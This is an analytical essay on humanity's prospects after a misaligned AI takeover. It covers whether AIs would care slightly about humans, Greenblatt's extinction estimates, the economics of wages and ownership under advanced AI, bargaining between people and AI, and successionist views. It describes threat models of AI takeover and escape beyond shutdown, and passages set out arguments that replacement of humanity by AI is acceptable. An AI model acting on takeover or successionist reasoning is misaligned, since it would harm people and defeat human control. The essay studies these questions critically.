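An AI might care about people because of how its developers trained it. Christiano argued that preferences form in messy ways, and that an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it in many ways. In a later exchange with Soares, he pointed out that humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, devote well over a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures. Companies also train AI to imitate people, who are often kind, and reward it for behaving kindly. Christiano thought this made it hard to predict with confidence that an AI would have no kindness at all, but he did not claim that it would make AI safe.

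In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, a critic cited the apparent kindness of existing chatbots. Soares replied that a system can predict what a caring person would say without caring itself. The critic answered that chatbots no longer just predict text, because companies train them further to favour some kinds of answer over others. Both points seem fair, but while people can still retrain a system, its kind behaviour, like any other good test result, is weak evidence that it cares.

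The other possible reason for an AI to care slightly about human survival is trade. An AI that spread through space might meet aliens who wanted humanity to survive and would give it something in return. It might keep people alive, or store scans of their brains, in case it met such aliens.

A stranger version, called *acausal trade*, involves agents that are too far away to contact or may not exist. Each side can still predict what the other would do. An AI might spare people because it expects distant agents to favour its goals where they are if AIs like it spare their makers. Christiano also suggested that humans who had kept control somewhere else could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had taken over, and reward the ones that treated people well. A real AI could not be sure it wasn't one of the simulated ones.

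In discussion of his notes, Greenblatt guessed that about 60 per cent of his case for an AI caring slightly about humans rested on the various kinds of trade. A commenter on Redwood Research's post gave trade with aliens only a 5 to 10 per cent chance of working, because the aliens would have to care about these particular humans and not be equally content with a trillion happy beings somewhere else. The same commenter thought that if AI kills humanity here, it probably does so almost everywhere, which would leave few surviving humans to offer a reward. Greenblatt had already responded to the first objection by arguing that only a small fraction of powerful beings would need to care, since keeping humans alive would take so few resources. But he accepts that an AI might not be interested in such bargains.

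### Forty-one stones and an anthill

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that needing few resources isn't a reason to do something. Hardly anyone keeps a pile of forty-one stones in the house, though it would take almost no effort. Most people could easily afford enough sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed, but they don't feed the ants. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, they conclude that an AI would spend 800 gigawatts on people only if it preferred this to everything else it could do with that power.

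Yudkowsky had already made this argument with an analogy to money in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). The Earth's share of the Sun's output is proportional to about $77 of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault can afford $77, but he won't send it to a stranger who asks for it, and Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence likewise wouldn't spare Earth's sunlight just because the loss would be small.

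Readers pointed out that Arnault does give to charity. One estimated his donations at about $100 million, more than a million times $77. Another objected that people would be asking the AI to let them keep something they already have, not to give them a gift. Yudkowsky had anticipated the charity objection and said it missed his point, which was only that wealth doesn't produce generosity by itself. Another reader defended Yudkowsky by asking why humans should come first, arguing that earlier generations of AI might have as good a claim to be preserved and that people set nothing aside for the Neanderthals.

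The anthill comparison works against anyone who thinks the size of the solar system is enough to keep people safe, but less well against Christiano and Greenblatt, who agree that an AI must care at least a little. People do sometimes pay to avoid killing animals that are of no use to them. British builders may have to delay a housing estate until someone has moved the great crested newts, a legally protected amphibian, and the delay costs them far more than a billionth of their budget. Ants on the same site get no such help. Cost has little to do with the difference; enough people wanted to save the newts to pass a law about it.

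The remaining dispute is over how easily an AI could come to want the right thing. Soares thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it good aims. *Niceness is unnatural* supports this by arguing that human kindness depends on a great many details, which a very different mind would fill in differently. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the book's supplement, rejects the idea that an AI with partly human values would give people part of the future. For example, an AI that had learned to like human approval might prefer a vast number of crude simulated people who praised it all day, in which case the real humans would still die.

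Christiano thought this made kindness sound more fragile than it is. A well-meaning person who tries to help another creature and finds that it hates the help can usually try something else or leave the creature alone. It is less clear that an AI would care about what people want, rather than about some feature of people that it happened to pick up on in training.

"Slight" caring can also mean different things. A person who likes tea a little and coffee much more may drink coffee every time. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with people in it and still give them up for one extra galaxy, since a billionth of the reachable universe contains at least that much. Greenblatt uses the term to mean a willingness to make small sacrifices when the need arises. He thinks most people would refuse to kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy, but he accepts that an AI that cared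 only about how matter ended up would have no reason to refuse.

In 2024 the forum post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly nice"?* reviewed the exchange and described it as unresolved, and it still appears to be.

### How the guesses add up to 25 per cent

Greenblatt begins with industrial expansion. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, for any of the reasons above. He then allows a 20 per cent chance that slight motivation would not be enough, because the AIs were impatient, could not agree to stop racing each other, or never got round to such a minor task. This leaves:

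0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He rounds this to 70 per cent. He also thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the AIs would care much more than slightly, which would overcome most of these problems, so he lowers the 20 per cent to about 15, making the result 0.85 × 0.85, or 72 per cent. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly. He ends up with about a 75 per cent chance that expansion spares most people and a 25 per cent chance that it kills a large share of them, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

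The table adds the two other causes he considers.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Greenblatt's other guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| AIs that want to kill people, or to change them in ways as bad as death | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

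His figures for the takeover itself apply only if expansion does not kill everyone. The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, he guesses that about 35 per cent of people die. The average is then:

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill more people in the takeover itself than stronger ones would, and failed attempts along the way could also kill many. But AIs that still needed human allies would have a reason to avoid a massacre. He is also somewhat reassured that human coups usually kill only a small part of the population. The comparison is weak, because coup leaders normally want people to govern, and an AI might not.

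He thinks AIs are unlikely to actively want people dead. An AI might acquire an odd desire involving humans because they appear so often in its training, but he expects that, after reflecting, it would probably settle on aims that had less to do with the people now alive.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the 85 per cent figure. The commenter who doubted the trade arguments also put the chance that training would produce the right kind of caring at only about 1 per cent, and the total at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Replacing 85 per cent with 12, and changing nothing else, lowers the chance that slight caring exists and is enough from 72 per cent to 10. Expansion would then kill a large share of people in nearly nine cases out of ten. If the same proportion of those cases ended in extinction, the chance of extinction from expansion alone would be a little over half.

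The two agree about most of the steps but reach very different answers, because nobody knows how to measure the number that matters most. Such guesses can also shift quickly. A participant in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* first gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered it to 20 per cent.

### What survival could mean

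An AI that cared only slightly about people might keep them alive in whatever way used the fewest resources. Greenblatt describes three possible ways, which would leave people with very different lives.

The option that would use the most resources is preserving the Earth, including its oceans, forests and climate. He thinks even this would probably take less than a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources. People might live much as before, but with no say in anything the AIs cared about.

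The AIs could keep people alive with fewer resources by putting them in shelters while industry destroyed everything outside. They could boil the oceans and strip the land of life, and people would survive on whatever air, food and living space the AIs gave them. Greenblatt counts this as survival in his guess about extinction, although the people in the shelters would have lost their homes, most other species and any way of looking after themselves.

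The way to keep people alive that uses the fewest resources is *uploading*, which means scanning their brains and running them as software. Greenblatt estimates that this would take perhaps a trillionth of the AIs' resources. It is not possible with present technology, and philosophers disagree about whether the uploaded person would be the same person or a copy. Greenblatt counts uploaded people as alive if they agree to it, or would agree after thinking it over, and as dead if they would not. By this standard, humanity could survive without any living human bodies, though anyone who thinks an upload is only a copy would call that extinction.

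Consent may not settle whether it is acceptable for AIs to move people into a simulation. If the AIs offered a choice between a cramped shelter and a comfortable simulated world, most people might choose the simulation, but the AIs would have made the alternative unpleasant. And an AI that stored people's brain scans but never ran them would not have saved anyone in any useful sense.

Survival could also be worse than death if AIs kept people for some purpose of their own or altered them to suit it, and Greenblatt says such outcomes are possible. One reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that people who argue AIs will care a little rarely mention this danger. An AI with a strong but distorted interest in humans could treat them much worse than an indifferent one would.

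Greenblatt counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover. People who survived the first years would still depend on the AIs keeping the same preferences, and on any later AIs sharing them. They could ask the AIs for more land or to repair a failing shelter, but they couldn't force the AIs to agree.

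## The case that people keep a place through trade, ownership and law

People would depend less on an AI's kindness if they had something to offer it, or if they owned it. Several economists think the frightening scenarios overlook this. They argue that people will be able to sell their work even if AI does everything better, and that AI's earnings will go to people as long as people own the machines. Both arguments assume that AIs stay under their owners' control. Another argument is that AIs outside their owners' control would gain more from trade and law than from war.

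### Work for people who are worse at everything

In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. This principle, called *comparative advantage*, depends on what each side gives up to make each product. In this invented example, an AI and a person can each translate pages or write small programs.

| | Pages per hour | Programs per hour | Programs given up for each page |
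|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Person | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

The AI is ten times as good as the person at translating and a hundred times as good at programming. The AI could write a whole program in the time it takes to translate a page, but the person could write only a tenth of one in the time they take. If the person translates for an hour instead of programming, they produce ten more pages and one fewer program. The AI can then translate ten fewer pages, which frees six minutes, and write ten programs in that time. The total number of pages stays the same, and there are nine more programs. Both sides gain if the person receives more than a tenth of a program but less than a whole one for each page.

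The economics blogger Noah Smith applies this to jobs in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published in 2024 and reposted in 2026. In his example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value an hour when used for a doctor's work and $2,000 when used for electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. The computing power is therefore used for engineering, and the human doctor sees the patient. If AI had made society extremely rich, the patient might pay the doctor very well.

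Smith claimed only that this was possible, and he reposted the essay partly because many readers thought he had promised it. His argument works only if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people equally, and computing power could be such a limit. A writer for Econlib likewise contrasts people, who run short of time, with AI, which runs short of computing power. Energy is different, because people need it too. Smith accepts that if companies could turn any amount of energy into more AI, starving people to get that energy might make economic sense. He expects governments to prevent this, and favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

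### A wage of one cent an hour

Comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade, but a person may not be able to live on them. Suppose, in the same invented example, that anyone can rent another copy of the AI for ten cents an hour. Each copy translates 100 pages in that time, so competition pushes the price of a page down to a tenth of a cent. A person who translates ten pages an hour then earns one cent. She would earn a tenth of that as a programmer, so she still gains by specialising in translation. But if she needs two dollars a day to stay alive, she can't earn enough, because it would take 200 hours of work.

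No employer will pay a worker much more than it costs to have AI do the same work. The table shows what different invented costs would mean for someone who needs two dollars a day.

| Cost of having AI do an hour of her work | Hours she must work each day |
|---|---|
| $10 | 0.2 |
| $1 | 2 |
| 20 cents | 10 |
| 1 cent | 200 |

The two-dollar figure could fall if AI made food cheaper, or rise if AI competed for farmland. Even today the market doesn't ensure that everyone can live on what they earn. About a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished, although each of them has a comparative advantage in something. Charlesd353's blog post *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* therefore treats the principle as an answer to who should do which job, not to who gets to eat.

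Smith rejects the objection that AI will become too cheap for any of this to matter. He argues that more AI makes society richer, and that a richer society finds more valuable things for AI to do. Using AI for a minor task would therefore always mean giving up another use. He is right that the price of computing power won't reach zero, but it could still fall far too low to support a person whose wage depends on it.

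He also points out that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years, which suggests that computing power is hard to expand even with plenty of energy. But the more expensive factories also make more and better chips, and the cost of a given calculation fell enormously over the decades in which factory costs rose. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a rebuttal of Smith, objects more broadly that the theory's simplifying assumptions fail with strong AI. That objection is fair if AI becomes very cheap, but much less so if it stays expensive. The two sides mostly disagree about what AI will be able to do and at what price.

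### Restrepo's model of wages

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate, have built formal models of the same problem, in which machines replace workers outright. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, they wrote of a "Malthusian destiny" that might follow superhuman AI, after the economist Thomas Malthus, who thought population growth would keep most people close to starvation. Korinek (2021) later explained in lecture slides that if machines can replace labour, competition sets wages at the cost of using the machines, which may be less than a person needs to live.

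In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out this result in more detail. He assumes that computers, controlling machines where necessary, can eventually do all valuable work, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. In his terms, *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or food, is work the economy needs more of to keep growing. Other work, perhaps including literature and hospitality, is *supplementary*.

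If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is:

output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the computing power of all machines, and H is the computing power it would take to replace every human worker. Each worker earns the value of what the computing power needed to replace her would produce, so labour's share of all income is H / (Q + H). If Q equals H, workers receive half of all income. If Q grows to 99 times H, they receive 1 per cent, although their wages have not changed.

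Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second, so eight billion brains perform about 10^26 to 10^28. All the world's computers together now perform about 10^21 and might reach 10^54 in the long run. Human brainpower would then be less than one part in 10^26 of the total. The estimates for the brain are very uncertain, but even if they were wrong by a factor of a million in either direction, the human share would still be tiny.

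Restrepo shows that AI has to do even the essential work that Ricardo's principle might seem to leave to people, though people may continue to help. The number of people is roughly fixed, so if only people could do some bottleneck task, the rest of the economy would soon outgrow it. In ordinary trade between a very large country and a very small one, the large country likewise makes both goods, and its costs set the prices.

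Some supplementary work may stay entirely human. Fortune (2026) presented this as the possibility that most jobs aren't important enough to automate. This offers workers limited comfort, because in Restrepo's model a job stays human only while the worker costs less than the computing power that would replace her. A receptionist might keep her job for life but never get a real pay rise, however rich the hotel's owners became.

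Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as in a world without AI. He reasons that a group of people could always move to a zone without AI and work as before. If they could produce more there than they earned outside, the wider economy would be using its resources inefficiently, which cannot happen in his model. But the people in the zone would need land, energy and minerals, and they might have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails when such resources are scarce. He replies that AI would help expand their supply, and that the sum of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise, but that doesn't help a worker who owns no land.

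Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, also question the good news from Restrepo's comparison, which starts from a world with no automation. Workers today already live in a partly automated world and could lose from further automation. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. The three economists also doubt that workers would still be paid what their work was worth if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

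### Where the models disagree about scarcity

Restrepo expects gradual change if computing power is the main limit on automation. Companies would automate one task at a time, starting with those that need the least computing power, and workers would move to the remaining tasks. If the main limit is instead that no one knows how to automate a task, workers may earn a large premium for doing it, but lose that premium as soon as someone finds a method.

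Computing power may well stay scarce for a long time. Thompson and colleagues report that the performance of ordinary processors improved by 52 per cent a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4 per cent a year in 2015–2018, though the specialised chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. According to an analysis they cite, people would remain the cheaper choice for decades in many visual tasks, such as checking goods for defects, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year.

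But scarce chips protect wages only if AI still needs many of them. Between 2014 and 2023, better training methods improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. If later improvements reduce the computing power needed to do a person's job, they lower the limit on that person's wage even if nobody builds another chip.

Workers don't necessarily benefit when something other than labour is scarce. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) adds a fixed supply of minerals to a model in which automation keeps advancing. Wages still fall to the return on capital within a finite time, because machines can replace labour at the margin and the mineral owners take part of the income.

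People would do much better if some essential task remained impossible to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy in which physical work is essential and only people can do part of it. Total output is:

output = A × C^(1−β) × P^β

C is intellectual work, P is physical work, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Workers then permanently receive a share β of all income, so if the economy grew a hundredfold, total wages would too. This result depends on there being an essential task that no robot can ever do at any price, and Restrepo assumes there isn't one.

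Checking AI's work might also provide people with lasting employment. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect pay for any measurable work to fall towards the cost of computing power. They think people could still earn money by verifying what AI has done and accepting legal responsibility for it. But they add that this might not last, because companies that automate junior jobs stop training the experts who would do the checking, and today's experts help train their replacements whenever they record how they make decisions.

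### Gradual and sudden job losses

These models mostly ignore how people organise themselves into companies. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper dated 31 October, builds its model around this. In this model, a company's output depends on its members' *competence*, or skill at their tasks, and their *coordination*, or how well they work together, and companies can rent any number of AI copies at a fixed price.

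In their illustrative economy, coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. Every company needs both skills, and a weakness in either holds it back:

competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)

A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, but a coder and a writer together average 5 in each skill and have a competence of 5. A team of people can therefore beat an AI that is better than a typical person working alone.

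When an AI like that arrives, all fourteen people in the example keep their jobs, but the coders' and writers' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90, where 1 is the rent of one AI copy. The AI companies produce more, which lowers the price of what everyone sells. If AI then becomes better than anyone at both coding and writing, but is still limited in coordination, the coders and writers earn only 0.39. They accept this because they would have 0.25 without a job.

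Imas and colleagues then raise the amount that people can get without a job from 0.25 to 1. This matters for anyone who can't live on less than the rent of an AI copy, because below that wage she has no reason, or no way, to keep working. How jobs disappear now depends on what AI gets better at:

- If AI's coordination stays just below the best human level and its task skills rise from 3 to 3.4, a mixed company reduces its human specialists little by little until none remain.
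- If its task skills stay at 4 and its coordination rises, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. AI-only companies then become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

In the second case, employment figures would give no warning, and tests of what one AI can do might not either, since a small improvement in how well AIs work together would be enough. Estimates cited in the paper put current AI teams between 0.48 and 0.68 on a similar scale, so doubling the number of agents raises output by only about 40 to 60 per cent. The exact thresholds come from invented numbers, and Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts.

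The paper also describes a scenario in which a superintelligence is better than people at everything, but the specialists in a small market keep their jobs because they can live on a quarter of what it costs to rent a copy of the AI. It doesn't consider what happens to those jobs if the superintelligence keeps improving.

### Living on what the machines earn

Horses also had a comparative advantage, in pulling things, but most of them lost their place once cars could make better use of the land and labour that stables required. Unlike horses, people can own capital. A person whose work is worth a cent an hour can live comfortably if she owns enough of the machines, just as retired people can already live on dividends.

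Suppose AI makes the world economy ten times as large, with output of about $1,000 trillion a year, and 95 per cent of that goes to owners of capital. If eight billion people owned equal shares, each would receive about $119,000 a year without working. If the poorest half of humanity instead owned 2 per cent of the capital, roughly their share of the world's wealth today, they would receive an average of $4,750 a year, or $13 a day. Many of them would own nothing and receive nothing. Much of what the others own now is houses, animals and small plots of land, which might not rise in value along with AI.

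Korinek and Stiglitz regard the distribution of income as AI's main economic challenge. They think a government could, under plausible conditions, compensate the losers through taxes that do not discourage production, even if machines came to dominate human labour. A land value tax is the standard example, because owners can't respond by making less land. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land or minerals, and sharing the income from it.

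The sums would be modest. Paying every person on Earth two dollars a day would cost about $5.8 trillion a year, less than 0.6 per cent of the output in this example. It is harder to ensure that people have a claim on the money. A government can tax companies in its jurisdiction, but a displaced worker in Malawi has no vote in the country where the data centres and their shareholders are. Even in that country, a government that no longer depends on workers may have less reason to keep sharing the proceeds.

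Shares seem safer than benefits because their owner doesn't have to ask for the income each year. But an owner who spends all her dividends while others reinvest theirs will own a shrinking part of the economy, and could end up rich but with relatively little power. Her shares also protect her only if courts keep enforcing her rights after people like her have lost their power.

Smith's argument assumes that people own AI, but he also worries that AIs might one day demand to own themselves. If they succeeded, the AIs would keep their own earnings, and people would have to live on what they could still sell, what they owned apart from AI, and what they could persuade the AIs to leave them.

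### Why an AI might prefer a deal

Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe the argument that even a superintelligence might gain by trading with people, because its time and computing power are limited. This is a reply to those who think humans would mean no more to an AI than ants and conclude that it would have no use for us. If the wage cap applied, though, the AI would pay people no more than it would cost to do the work itself.

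The economist Joshua Gans disputes the prediction that a superintelligence would kill everyone because humans might threaten its existence. He argues that people won't threaten something that makes them so much money, and cites their reluctance to slow AI development as evidence. He concludes that a superintelligence would have this motive for killing people only if it stopped being economically valuable to them.

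This weakens the case for a pre-emptive attack, but people don't act as a single group. A government that profited from an AI might protect it while a rival government tried to destroy it, or while a laboratory built a competitor. Gans's argument also doesn't address the danger that an indifferent AI's industry could harm people as a side effect.

Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI start-up Mechanize, argues more broadly that a settlement can leave both sides better off than a war, which destroys things they both want. Rational opponents usually fight only if they misjudge each other's strength, can't trust each other to keep a promise, or want something they can't divide. Barnett sees no good reason to expect these problems between people and AI. If transformative AI arrives this century, he puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5 per cent, and considers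 it highly likely that people will at some point trade with AIs that don't fully share their values.

Suppose an AI has a chance p of winning a war over the world's resources, and the war would cost it a fraction c of their total value. It can expect to end up with p − c by fighting, so it won't accept less than that in a settlement. The most that people can obtain is therefore:

people's largest share = (1 − p) + c

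With invented figures of 98 per cent for p and 3 per cent for c, people could get up to 5 per cent of everything. If the AI grows stronger, so that p rises to 99.9 per cent and c falls to 0.1 per cent, a deal would still leave both sides better off than war, but people could get at most 0.2 per cent.

### The reply to Barnett

According to a published reply to Barnett, some negotiation is likely, but people would get poor terms. In the extreme case where the AI is sure to win (p = 1), people can demand no more than the resources the AI would use up in exterminating them. Spreading diseases or destroying food supplies might take far fewer resources than giving people what they need to live.

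Barnett suggested that people might do well with only about 0.01 per cent of resources. That could be true if the total grew large enough, but at first people would need far more. Housing everyone as densely as in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 people per square kilometre, would take roughly 5 per cent of the world's ice-free land, not counting the farmland that now feeds them. People also use nearly all the raw materials the world produces.

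People could try to raise the cost of war by threatening to destroy things the AI wanted. According to the reply, even every nuclear weapon on Earth would probably not be enough once an AI had spread so widely that nobody could switch it off. The reply also disputes Barnett's view that the usual causes of war would be absent. The AI might be unable to prove its strength without doing serious harm, or might prefer to hide it, and humanity might not respond to the proof as a single rational party would.

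The hardest problem is making the agreement last. A deal that suits the AI this year may not suit it in ten years, when it would lose much less in a war. People who foresaw this might refuse the deal or attack while they still had a chance. One possible solution is a device that automatically destroys something valuable to the AI if the AI breaks the agreement, but the device would have to keep working as the AI got better at disabling it.

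Barnett answered the criticism at length, and the two sides are closer than they might seem. The critic thinks a bargain might prevent extinction but probably wouldn't preserve present living standards, let alone lift billions of people out of poverty. He also thinks a one-in-twenty chance of everyone dying is much too high a risk to take to develop AI quickly.

Law might make a promise to people more reliable than a private bargain would. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people facing much more capable machines would be like someone choosing a country to retire to. Retired people have little work to sell, so they care mainly about whether the country respects their property. Hanson thought people could prosper for a long time if the machines used the same laws to keep the peace with people as they used among themselves. Machines that let another machine rob people might then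 have to worry about their own property.

This argument works best if there are many AIs that have property to protect, don't trust their rivals, and can't agree on a law that protects only AIs. A single AI in control would not need courts because it would have no rivals.

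## The view that being replaced could be acceptable

Most people who expect AI to take control treat it as a loss, but a small number of researchers and writers think it could be acceptable. They compare advanced AI to a child that outgrows and outlives its parents, and call the change *succession*. They disagree about what a successor would have to be like and what should happen to the people alive when it takes over.

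### Moravec's retired humans

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that humanity would lose its place to "its own artificial progeny", but denied that this would be oblivion (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's Mind Children*). People already pass on much through books and computers as well as through genes. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, human culture could continue "without us, and without the genes that built us". He mainly asked that a successor carry on this culture. AbeBooks' description of his later book *Robot* quotes him as expecting machines to "share our goals and values".

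Moravec's plan for living people was generous, though his forecast sounds like one of extinction. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected robots to take over production and leave most people without wages. Voters would then tax the robot companies, pay themselves pensions, and lower the retirement age until it approached birth. Robots would not get the vote, and their makers would build company law, human rights, and a duty to suppress outlaws into their software. Moravec had few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it.

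Anyone who wanted to become a machine could do so, but would have to leave Earth. They would give up their pension, their vote and their legal standing as humans, and receive enough money to set up a home in space. There they would compete with robot companies that no longer answered to human customers or voters, and any who fell behind would probably be eaten for their materials and useful thoughts.

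In Moravec's plan, machines take over from humans mostly away from Earth, which remains a reserve for people. But the reserve lasts only as long as the robot companies obey laws written by far less capable humans and can hold off neighbours that might grow to the size of planets. Moravec's pensioners could also vote, but nobody would need them, which is the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

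### Sutton's four steps and Faggella's "worthy successor"

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI, or to people augmented by AI, was inevitable. He gave four reasons:

1. No government or shared view of how the world should be run dominates humanity.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
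3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton regards this as a major stage in the history of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He expects designers to understand the minds they make and to change them on purpose, whereas parents can make intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works. He named no values that a successor must have. When Patel suggested giving AI good values, as parents try to do with their children, Sutton asked whether there were any universal values that everyone could agree on. His main condition was that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on living people.

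According to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella thinks advanced AI should aim at an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" it, rather than humanity, to decide the future of life. He calls this a "worthy successor", a phrase Moravec had used in 1994. Faggella wants it to be conscious and to keep developing new abilities and experiences, an open-ended capacity he calls *potentia*.

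David Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes Faggella to mean that people have a moral duty to create a superior species "and then step aside". Shapiro once believed something similar but no longer does. Faggella's definition covers only who should decide the future, so people could step aside and still live. It also doesn't specify whose preference counts. For example, an engineer might gladly hand the future to her AI when her neighbours don't want her to.

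### Inevitable, good, and worth hastening

People often conflate three separate claims about succession: that it is inevitable, that it is good, and that it is urgent. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Google co-founder Larry Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes a Vox definition of successionists as people who want to "usher in" AI as humanity's heir even if humans go extinct.

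Even if AI replacing humanity is inevitable, that does little to show it is acceptable. Ageing has been inevitable so far, and few people welcome it. Hendrycks expects selection to favour AIs over humans, and he considers that a catastrophe. Sutton's reasons also don't quite prove that replacement is inevitable. Nobody can forbid superintelligence now, because there is no world authority, but rivals have sometimes agreed to limit other dangerous technologies. The most intelligent people don't usually run countries, although the gap between a superintelligence and a person might be large enough to make that comparison useless. Even if all four steps of his argument hold, they show that AI ends up with most of the power, but they don't show that anyone dies.

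Sutton accepts that succession could go well or badly, but he has been less guarded elsewhere. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects superintelligent agents to be an "unalloyed good". In *The future of AI*, a talk at UCLA in February 2026, he urged people to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Patel agreed with all four steps of Sutton's argument but drew a more cautious conclusion. He said that someone living under the tsar could be quite sure that Russia needed to change and still want to know what kind of change was on offer before supporting it.

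The case for hurrying is that a successor might fill the galaxies with good lives, so each year of delay wastes some of them. The waste is real but tiny, about one part in 5.5 billion of the reachable universe each year. Suppose a successor built now has a chance *p* of turning out well, and waiting *T* years would raise that chance by Δ. Waiting is then better if, approximately:

Δ / p > T / 5.5 billion

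If *p* is 50 per cent, waiting a hundred years is worthwhile if it improves the odds by just one chance in 110 million. Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2003, when he argued that anyone who cares about the size of the future should put safety far ahead of speed. This calculation omits the possibility that a war or another disaster during the century prevents any successor from arriving. It also omits the people who would die waiting for cures that AI might find, though that is a reason to hurry for the sake of humans, not of their replacements. Faggella has called the current race to build such systems reckless.

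### A civilisation with nobody in it

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also described what a worthless succession might look like. He imagined a society richer and more technically advanced than ours, but with no beings who are conscious or whose welfare matters, and called it "a Disneyland without children".

Nobody would have to choose this outcome. Bostrom supposed that digital minds might compete by handing tasks to specialised programs, such as one for arithmetic and another for negotiation. Firms that bought the best program for each job would outcompete firms that employed whole minds. If consciousness depends on how a whole mind fits together, it could disappear while output kept rising. On the view that things matter only if they matter to someone, the resulting world would have no more value than an empty universe.

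Moravec was confident that this wouldn't happen. He saw "the beginnings of awareness" in robots' models of the world, according to organism.earth, and described a robot's ability to preview its own actions as "a kind of consciousness". This is a very low standard, since a chess program also previews its moves.

The philosopher David Chalmers developed a better argument for machine consciousness. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons, one at a time, with chips that do exactly the same job, so that her behavior never changes. If her experience faded during the operation, she would still sincerely insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds this very implausible and concludes that she would stay conscious. But the argument applies to machines that copy the workings of a brain in detail. It gives much less support for consciousness in an AI with a different design that learned to talk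 about feelings from human writing, because such an AI would talk about them whether or not it had any.

A successionist can accept that the machines might not be conscious and still think replacement is worth the risk. If machines could one day support a trillion times as many lives as humanity, even a 1 per cent chance that those lives were conscious might seem to outweigh everyone now alive. But this is a reason to create successors, not to let people die. Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would take less than a billionth of the machines' resources. If that is right, sparing them would sacrifice almost nothing if the machines turned out to be conscious, and would save everything of value if they didn't. Consciousness alone also wouldn't make replacement acceptable, because conscious machines could be miserable.

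### Loyalty and inheritance

Some people would object to being replaced even by a happy and conscious successor. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude, after careful study, that the universe would be better without humans. He thought a person could reasonably refuse to weigh the aliens' reasons and side with humanity, much as a mother doesn't need to prove that her child is better than others before caring for him.

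The obvious reply is that people have used the same kind of loyalty to justify racism and cruelty to animals. Faggella told the Wall Street Journal, according to Futurism, that moral value won't belong forever to creatures with opposable thumbs. But Williams's position doesn't require anyone to think that other minds are worthless, so a person who holds it can oppose cruelty to AIs and still object to losing her home to them.

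Robin Hanson accepts loyalty to descendants and argues that AIs are among them. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he takes the word as a technical term from the general theory of selection, where a descendant is a similar future thing that an earlier thing causes. DNA is only one way of passing on features, and AIs are already inheriting human culture. By this definition, a novel is a descendant of its author, and a pebble set rolling by another pebble that someone kicked is also a descendant. Hanson says the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most features and are most likely to spread. One response to his essay was that people rarely care about descendants as such, but care about particular people and about humanity. Patel made a related point to Sutton, who thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. Patel said that kinship would not make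 parents comfortable about handing over power if they knew the next generation would be Nazis.

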